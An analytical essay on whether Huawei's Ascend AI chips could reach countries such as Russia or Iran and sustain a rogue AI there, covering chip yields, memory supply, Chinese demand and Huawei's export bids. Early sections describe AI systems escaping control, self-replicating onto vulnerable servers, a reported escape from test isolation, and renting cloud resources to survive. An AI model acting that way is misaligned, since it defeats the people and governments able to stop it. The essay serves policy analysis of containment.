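# Chinese AI chips as a source of computing power for rogue AI in uncooperative countries

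## What an AI haven is and why the source of its chips matters

An AI haven is a country whose government cannot or will not help others find and shut down a rogue AI within its borders. A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acquires resources outside the control of any person or institution entitled to stop it. The scenario is hypothetical, but part of it can already be studied, because a rogue AI would need computers, and a capable one would need accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's accelerators. The United States restricts access to them through export controls, which are government rules that ban sales of goods, technology or services to foreign users or require a license for them. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, makes rival accelerators called Ascend. If countries that cannot buy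 American chips, especially Russia and Iran, could buy Ascend chips instead, a haven might get its hardware from China.

The Chinese government also matters because it could shut down a rogue AI on its own territory, warn other governments and pressure the buyers of Chinese hardware, or it could do none of this. Writers on chip supply, export policy and loss of control have mostly treated these subjects separately. Any answer has to be inferred from their combined work, and few of them draw that inference themselves.

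### Rogue AI and the countries that might shelter it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This can happen by accident, for instance when many automated systems interact faster than people can oversee them. A rogue AI is the adversarial case, in which the system itself works against human control. Containing it means cutting off what it needs to keep running, and Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Some of these are enough on their own to sustain a system in one region. If governments relax their emergency measures while copies remain, the danger returns, so a single haven could undo a successful clean-up everywhere else. Acting inside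 another country requires either coordination with it or a breach of its sovereignty.

Governments could fail to coordinate for ordinary reasons. One may be hostile to whoever is asking for help, earn money from the data centre, or disbelieve the warning. Another may be willing to help but have no inspectors who can find the right building. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares the future of AI regulation to offshore finance and to shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape rules on safety, tax and working conditions. This practice flourishes even though ships are large and easy to track. The comparison applies only partly to rogue AI, because Nussbaum was writing about human firms that dodge regulation. A country that registers a ship knows it has done so, whereas a country could host a rogue AI without knowing it.

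Two events in 2026 made the scenario harder to dismiss. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models could break into simple, deliberately vulnerable servers and install working copies of a model, which could then repeat the process. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither event produced an AI running abroad on its own hardware, and the replication study did not test whether models would choose to copy themselves.

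Better test security may not be enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the July incident from inside OpenAI. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. The worry also reached Congress, where the office of Representative Ted Lieu published an item in August titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

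It is less clear how governments would respond to an escaped system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials facing AI agents that had spread through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage. The scenario assumed that the spread had already happened, so the exercises provide little evidence of how likely it is.

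Threatening a rogue AI is a poor substitute for having access to its hardware. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats and weighs consequences. Sanctions, lawsuits and even force may have no effect on an AI that has secured its own computing power and energy, but they still affect the people who own the building, pay for the electricity and supply the spare parts. This is the main reason to ask where a haven's chips come from and who physically holds them.

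### What the hardware does

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual standard of comparison for accelerators. Huawei's Ascend family includes the older 910B; the 910C, its best chip in 2025; and two versions of the 950, the 950PR and the 950DT. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, "chip" can mean either one piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package with several dies in it. A logic die does the calculating. Most leading accelerators also have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies, and it supplies data to the processor very quickly.

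Memory matters because it can limit how fast a language model writes. The model first processes the user's whole request, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading its parameters from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Huawei has designed its two current chips around this difference. The 950PR, for the first stage, moves 1.6 terabytes a second and probably doesn't use HBM, which is scarce in China. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and is meant for work that depends most on memory speed.

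Creating a model (training) takes far more hardware than running it (inference). Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes), while a cluster of only a few can run it. This gap makes the idea of a haven far more plausible, because a country with far too few accelerators to train an advanced model may have plenty to run one.

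A model is easy to move because its parameters, or weights, are a file of numbers. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a cheap external drive. A rogue AI could copy its own weights into a haven over the internet, or run an open-weight model that is already there. But the accelerators have to arrive by ship, truck or plane, so governments can watch for shipments and sometimes stop them.

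Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's theoretical processing power by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so a thousand of them count as roughly 500 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI computing at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

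H100-equivalents leave out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. For inference, however, the unit can also understate Chinese chips. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's much stronger B300, although it is far behind on arithmetic per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* found that Chinese chips compete seriously in inference but still fall short in training. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. A rogue AI needs only inference to keep running, so H100-equivalents may understate how useful Ascend chips are for that purpose.

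### The chain of conditions

Five things have to happen before Chinese accelerators sustain a rogue AI in a haven:

1. China makes enough accelerators to have some to spare.
2. Some of them leave the country.
3. Some of those reach a state that does not cooperate.
4. A rogue AI gains use of them.
5. Nobody with power over the chips stops it.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A shortage of HBM may keep production below what Chinese customers want. Beijing may keep the chips at home, or exports may go only to countries that would help in an emergency. Chinese sellers may avoid Russia and Iran for fear of secondary sanctions, which a state imposes on foreign firms that deal with a party it has sanctioned.

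A rogue AI also can't use a haven's chips until it gains access to them. Air and colleagues point out that a model can copy itself only to a machine with enough accelerator memory and disk space. Few servers open to the internet qualify, and they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that are both reachable and poorly defended. A rogue AI could also rent access. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and online job platforms, because a rogue AI might use all of them to gather resources. Companies in a haven might not carry out these checks.

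Even a rogue AI that is already running may not last. Its host government can change its mind once the AI harms the host country, and other states can pressure it to do so. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of states that refuse to have their chips tracked. The states applying this pressure would still need to know where the AI is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider shutdown fairly simple technically if the AI stays inside data centres, but warn that finding its hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

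The five conditions are not independent, because one cause can affect several of them. A large Chinese surplus would lower prices, make exports more attractive and put more chips into the hands of resellers. A breakdown in relations between Washington and Beijing could make China more willing to supply Russia and less willing to help if something went wrong there. Where one cause pushes several conditions in the same direction, the chance that all five hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If each condition had an even chance, that product would be about 3%.

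Barnett finds similar links between factors in a related problem, how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Geopolitical change makes hardware harder to track, makes states more likely to refuse inspection, and weakens enforcement. Some links may work in the opposite direction. A country that buys openly from Huawei may come to depend on the company for software and repairs, which would give China some influence over how the machines are used.

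### How the chips could get there, and who would hold them

The simplest channel is a sale of chips. The buyer receives accelerators, or cards that carry them, such as Huawei's Atlas 350, which uses the 950PR. The buyer then has to build or find servers for them. After delivery, the buyer owns the hardware and keeps it on its own premises. The manufacturer may know the first customer but not which building the chips are in.

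Huawei also sells complete systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks into one machine, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. The buyer has physical possession of this hardware too, but the system is bulky and draws nearly four times the power of a comparable Nvidia configuration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A buyer would probably want the supplier's help to install and maintain it, so Huawei would be more likely to know where it is, and outsiders would be more likely to notice it.

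An overseas cloud company keeps the accelerators in its own data centre and rents out access to them over the network. If that data centre is outside the haven, the company can cut the customer off, and the government of the host country can order it to. Barnett recommends cloud access over sales to small buyers because it keeps the chips in a few large sites that governments can track. The advantage shrinks if a Chinese provider builds inside the haven, because the company would hold the machines but the local government would control the territory.

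Foreign ownership does little to protect a data centre from dangers in the region around it. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

Resale and diversion are the hardest to follow. Part of this trade is the grey market, in which resellers sell genuine chips without authorisation from the maker or under export rules. The maker may not know who ends up with the hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that importers can redirect American chips after they arrive in China and that shell companies can hide the real user. The same methods should work for Chinese chips bound for Russia or Iran. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may never appear in the financial and supply records that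 investigators use to trace chips.

### Two disputes

Analysts can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether Chinese accelerators will be available abroad. Those who expect scarcity point to Huawei's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who judged that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026. On this view, Chinese customers will take whatever Huawei can make. The opposing argument is that a haven needs only enough hardware to run a model, which even a small industry might supply if a small share of its chips leaked abroad. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to measure share of world output, which matters in a technological race, or the absolute number of chips, which matters for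 a haven. Barnett similarly argues that even if governments can track most of the world's chips, enough untracked ones could defeat their efforts.

Analysts also have reason to disagree about whether Beijing would help or obstruct action against a haven. Barnett thinks the United States and China could plausibly build a system of restraint together, each bringing in its own allies. China would then be the most useful partner against a haven in a country friendly to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead assume rivalry and propose a form of deterrence in which states respond to a competitor's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A government that expects sabotage has a motive to hide its data centres and to doubt a foreign warning that one of them contains a rogue AI.

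American suspicion of China could also do harm. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI for the attack. If officials first blamed China wrongly, they could lose the Chinese cooperation they would soon need. Beijing's attitude will matter even if few Ascend chips ever leave China, because the largest stock of them will then be in China, and whether a rogue AI could survive on it will depend mainly on the Chinese authorities.

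## The case that China has no accelerators to spare

Chinese companies already want more AI accelerators than China can make, so sending any to a haven would worsen the shortage at home. In his Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Chris McGuire expects this shortage to grow. American export controls limit both the quality and the number of Chinese chips, while the computing power used to train a leading AI model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. McGuire concludes that China can't equip large data centres at home and abroad at the same time. The 35,000 Nvidia chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 together had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year.

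Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It modelled Huawei's supply of each part and found that HBM limits how many chips the company can finish. If this is right, building more processor factories would do little to create a surplus until China also makes much more memory.

### How Huawei makes an Ascend

Huawei designs the Ascend but depends on other companies for most of the manufacturing. A contract manufacturer prints the logic dies on silicon wafers, and memory companies make the HBM. An assembly company then mounts the dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose fine wiring carries data between them. A shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips.

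The logic dies now come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, out of China. SMIC uses an older type and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay with 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. A lower number means smaller, denser transistors, though it no longer matches any actual dimension on the chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

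To get more computing power from the same process, Huawei has to use more silicon, which lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The yield is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%, while a die of 800 square millimetres with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%.

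The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. The same formula gives yields of about 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working pairs. These yields are illustrative and not measured Ascend figures, but they show why Huawei would accept a smaller chip.

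They also help explain why the 950 has less processing power than the 910C before it, which McGuire read as a sign of trouble. McGuire suspected that TSMC had illicitly made most of the older chips' dies and that SMIC was struggling to replace them. A teardown cited by Epoch AI did find TSMC logic dies in the 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei appears to have designed the 950 for SMIC's factories instead.

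Assembly causes further losses. A package with more dies and memory stacks has more places to fail, and each failure wastes more of these expensive parts. This matters for later Ascends because Huawei will have to get most of its planned improvement through 2028 from larger dies or more dies per package.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Chinese accelerator production. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning dies of ordinary memory, making vertical connections through them and bonding them into a stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces plenty of ordinary memory but has only begun to make HBM in quantity, and the other Chinese supplier, XMC, is much smaller. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could build more than five million 910C accelerators in 2026 if it had HBM for every advanced logic die that Chinese factories could make. They expected it to build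 about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

### What Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this total on how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
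| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Together these chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. The 5.9 million chips expected from Nvidia are each far more powerful, and together they equal 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

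Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs. Huawei can make this many because the 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. It seems to use memory similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT was already making in volume at the start of 2026. Slow memory hurts performance least in the first stage of inference, so Huawei can use the 950PR for that stage and save its HBM for the 950DT.

The 910Cs are fewer but contribute nearly 40% of the computing power, and all of their memory comes from abroad. Some of it is smuggled, and that amount is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch's analysts treated unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of restricted HBM, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and call the result highly speculative. If no memory had been smuggled in 2025 or 2026, the total for 2026 would fall by about 230,000 chips, to roughly 1.27 million.

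The 950DTs may also arrive later than the model assumes. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters on 17 September 2026 that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. According to the transcript in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu also said the available supply of 950PRs was not very large. That could mean 750,000 is too high, or only that it is small compared with demand.

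### When the foreign memory runs out

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in the month between the rules' announcement and enforcement. Each 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026.

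After that, production will depend on how fast CXMT can expand. The model starts from SemiAnalysis estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes XMC adds another 10%, all for Huawei. Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes another five months.

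On these assumptions, Chinese HBM supports enough Ascend chips to match about 120,000 H100s in 2026 and around one million in 2028. The 2028 figure is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output from all sources in 2026, so if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would need about two years to return to its present level. It could do better by continuing to make chips with slower memory, which this projection leaves out.

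The same projected output for 2028 equals 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, nearly three times the figure for processing power. Memory bandwidth often matters more to a haven than processing power does.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China's memory makers start two million wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Epoch AI describes this calculation as much rougher than its others, and Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. But Huawei would be producing at least 13 times its estimated 2026 output, so the case for scarcity is much stronger for the next two years than for the end of the decade.

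### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Department of Commerce said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch estimates a total of 800,000.

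Estimates differ partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two logic dies, and many dies never become finished chips because there is no memory to go with them. An estimate of what SMIC could make in 2025 would miss the chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC dies. That omission might explain the low government figure, though the Council's account does not describe the department's method.

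Analysts also disagree about SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and all of it would be enough for tens of millions a year. They therefore judged the figure of 200,000 to be far too low. But SMIC also makes phone processors, and has had good commercial reasons to give them most of its capacity.

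Huawei's statements fit the higher estimates better. Xu said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 systems with 384 910C processors each, which comes to at least 384,000 chips. Production of 200,000 chips a year could barely have supplied these systems, and Huawei also sells 910Cs in other forms.

The forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Ascend production to fall that year unless more foreign HBM arrived, and thought Huawei would make fewer than a million. McGuire assumed one million in his median case and two million in his aggressive one. Epoch later estimated 1.5 million. Patel's team seems to have been about right on Chinese HBM, which it thought would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, and the chip that Huawei is making in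 the largest numbers in 2026 probably uses such memory. Huawei could surprise forecasters in the same way again.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces. Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and smaller makers would produce the other 20%, or roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Most of them can't create a surplus, because they need HBM from the same suppliers as Huawei. If Huawei's planned factories free up capacity at SMIC, Cambricon could have more logic dies made there, but it would still need more HBM.

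### Demand inside China

Even the highest of these estimates falls short of Chinese demand. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026. Huawei then raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei could exaggerate demand to make its chips look attractive, but it couldn't easily charge 60% more unless buyers had few alternatives.

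Two projects could absorb most of the supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards. If those are 950DTs too, the two projects together need about 416,000, nearly a third more than the year's estimated production. Some deliveries will probably fall in 2027, and the two projects may overlap, but in either case few chips would be left for anyone else.

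Better Chinese chips may make the shortage worse by attracting training work. Chinese laboratories have mostly trained their models on Nvidia hardware and used Huawei's Ascends for inference. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascends and had to go back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Xu says that tests of training on the 950DT have gone well, and he expects a large amount of training to move to it in 2027. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. Since training takes far more hardware than inference, each laboratory that switches will add a large new order.

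Satellite images give a more independent view of how much hardware China has installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the growth of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had already reached about 80,000 in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would have more than ten times Horinger's computing power by August 2026. Huawei is constructing another building at Horinger for 100,000 Ascend 950s, and Epoch expects it to open in early 2028.

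Xu thinks the supply of AI hardware will catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China. If so, any Ascend chip that goes abroad before then will be one that a Chinese customer wanted.

### Why a shortage does not rule out exports

Scarcity makes large exports unlikely, but it doesn't determine who gets the chips. Governments and companies often send scarce goods abroad when they want a foothold in a market, a political favour or a better price. Xu said that Huawei gives priority to Chinese customers with urgent needs but also supplies a very limited number of foreign ones, who either can't get another product or want an alternative. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported the same policy. Xu named no countries, but the buyers without another source are those that American export controls shut out, and they might include a haven.

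Beijing has reasons to accept a somewhat smaller supply of chips at home. The Straits Times describes Huawei as the leader of a government-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to open the service to customers worldwide on 30 November 2026. McGuire's argument that China can't supply large data centres both at home and abroad remains sound, but a haven would not need one of the world's largest data centres.

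A small shipment would use very little of China's chip supply. One 384-chip system is less than 0.03% of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects China to produce in 2026, and 1% of that production would be 15,000 chips. Chinese officials could approve exports on this scale for political reasons even while every large customer at home was still waiting for chips.

Older hardware is another possible source. Adding SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch's for 2026 gives about 2.8 million Ascends. Their owners could resell them, but have little reason to while computing power is scarce. The 910Bs will probably be resold first as newer chips arrive.

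High prices discourage ordinary buyers on the grey market, but they also increase the profit from diverting a shipment to someone who can't buy legally. Smugglers still bring modest quantities of Nvidia's best chips into China, despite strong demand for them everywhere else. There is no obvious reason why smugglers could not take Ascend chips out of China in the same way.

Imports could also ease the shortage. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Chinese companies could then spare some Ascends, and McGuire warned that these companies might build data centres around the world. Imports have not reached that scale so far. ServerNews reported that Nvidia had started to ship small batches, which brought in less than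 1% of its data centre revenue.

### Which figures would weaken the case

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the planned launch of its Ascend 960 chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) listed a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company now plans to launch a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third. McGuire had expected Huawei to need until late 2027 to launch a chip better than the H200, so that estimate may be about nine months too late.

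An earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more chips. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is enough for two standard 950DTs, or three of the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. While HBM remains scarce, moving to the new model will therefore leave Huawei with fewer accelerators from the same supply. Huawei also cut the largest 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水：「它」規模縮水* (2026) took this as a sign that production capacity and HBM are still short.

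The 960PR could matter more for exports. If it uses slower memory, as the 950PR probably does, Huawei could again make hundreds of thousands of chips beyond the number that HBM supply allows. Epoch's projection for 2028 does not include them.

McGuire's median assumption for 2027 is two million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about one million H100s, and the aggressive assumption is four million, equivalent to about two million H100s. Output near the higher figure would show that HBM was limiting production much less than Epoch thinks, especially if CXMT were also devoting well over 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year. Epoch's figure for 2028 is one million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM. A total of three or four million H100-equivalents that year would be hard to explain without either a much faster expansion at CXMT or a large supply of chips that don't need HBM. Chip counts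 alone will become less useful, because one Ascend 960 should have about twice the computing power of a 950.

Production would still have to catch up with demand before China had a surplus. Price changes may be an earlier sign of this than production estimates, which analysts revise for years afterwards. If Huawei reversed its 60% price increase on the 950DT, or if Chinese customers could get large orders filled within weeks, the shortage would be ending well before Xu's date of 2029.

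## The case that Chinese accelerators will spread abroad

Huawei has reason to sell accelerators abroad before it has met demand at home, because it may lose more by missing a foreign tender than by making a domestic customer wait. A Chinese company that must wait six months for Huawei's Ascend chips will probably still buy them, since American export controls leave it few alternatives. A foreign government that chooses Nvidia instead may train its staff and write its software for Nvidia hardware, then keep buying it for years.

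A first sale would also help win later ones. *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) says that Huawei's recent bid in Egypt matters mainly as a precedent, because a completed sale would prove that foreigners want Chinese AI hardware and that Huawei can deliver it. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) says that the company that supplies the chips may also supply software, technical support, security systems, maintenance and the next generation of hardware, which could make it hard for the customer to leave.

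This relationship would give the Chinese government influence. The Egyptian data centres would support military work, surveillance and a national population database, so their builder would have a lasting role in how the Egyptian state operates. A few thousand chips could be enough to start such a relationship.

### David Sacks's argument

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, cited Huawei's foreign ambitions as an argument against the AI diffusion rule. This Biden administration regulation would have given 18 trusted partners unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips and limited sales to most other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

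Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, reports that Sacks justified the repeal by sharing news of a speech in which a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country's new AI programme would run on Ascend chips. The argument is that countries unable to buy enough American chips will buy from Huawei instead, and American companies will lose those markets.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls on China itself a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Those controls may well have strengthened Huawei, but they don't stop a third country from buying Nvidia chips. Only limits on sales to that country could push it towards Huawei, and Sacks wanted to remove those limits.

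The main counterargument is that Huawei has too few chips to export to take over a foreign market. The deputy minister's office undercut Sacks's example by retracting the remarks about Huawei within days. Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Its small output in 2025 also left few chips for large foreign orders.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Malaysia and Egypt both seriously considered Huawei more than a year after the repeal of the diffusion rule, so the rule can't have been their only reason. Egypt then announced a large data centre with Nvidia hardware, which suggests that American companies can win when they are free to compete. But letting them compete is of little use against a haven in Russia or Iran, because the United States is not going to offer Nvidia chips to either country.

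### The export record

No Ascend export had ever been confirmed by late August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The main public attempts to sell Ascends or rent them to foreign customers since 2025 are:

| Date | Customer | Status | Chips | Location of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | Announcement, then retraction | None sold | None in Malaysia |
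| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | Offers without a contract | A few thousand 910Bs | Not delivered |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible cloud service under study | No figure | Undecided |
| August 2026 | Egyptian government | Bid in a tender | 2,008, mostly 950DTs | Egypt, if Huawei wins |
| September 2026 | Malaysian government | Evaluation, nothing signed | 910Cs, number unclear | Malaysia, if it buys |
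| November 2026 | Foreign users of a cluster in Shantou | Rented service in operation | 950DTs, no figure | China |
| 30 November 2026 | Overseas customers of Huawei Cloud | Rented service on sale | Ascend 950s, no figure | No location given |

In 2025, Huawei offered its Ascend 910B chips to potential buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips* names the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in the Emirates as one of them and says that interest was limited. Huawei was reserving its better chip, the 910C, for Chinese companies. The chip shortage therefore limited foreign buyers to the 910B, but it did not stop Huawei from seeking sales abroad.

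The Latin American plan was much less definite. In *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in the region, said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its cloud and AI services there. He gave no timeline and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Huawei would normally keep ownership of chips in its own cloud, although Stan later described this as a plan to sell them.

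Egypt is the most detailed case. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its 950DT chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950DTs or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. It expected construction to take 12 months. If every chip were a 950DT, the total would equal about 1,000 H100s. Stan compares it to a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors, each several times as powerful as an H100.

The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September. Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi agreed to expand cooperation on AI. But soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre that would use Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Later that month, the communications ministry was also preparing a cooperation agreement with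 Nvidia, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026).

No public sign of a Huawei contract has appeared since then. The Nvidia project does not necessarily rule one out, because Huawei bid for government data centres and Egypt could buy from both suppliers. A government might prefer Chinese hardware for military and surveillance work if it feared that Washington could cut off support for American systems. It would also be unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a data centre used for that work.

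In September 2026, Malaysia again considered using Huawei's chips, this time for a 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) project managed by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was leaning towards the 910C but had signed nothing. Buying the chips would make it the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the government considered the decision purely commercial.

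If Malaysia spent half of the budget on accelerators at $20,000 each, it could buy about 12,000, six times as many as Huawei offered Egypt. The price is an assumption, and buildings, networks and software could take more than half the money. Even so, the project could be much larger than any of Huawei's earlier foreign offers.

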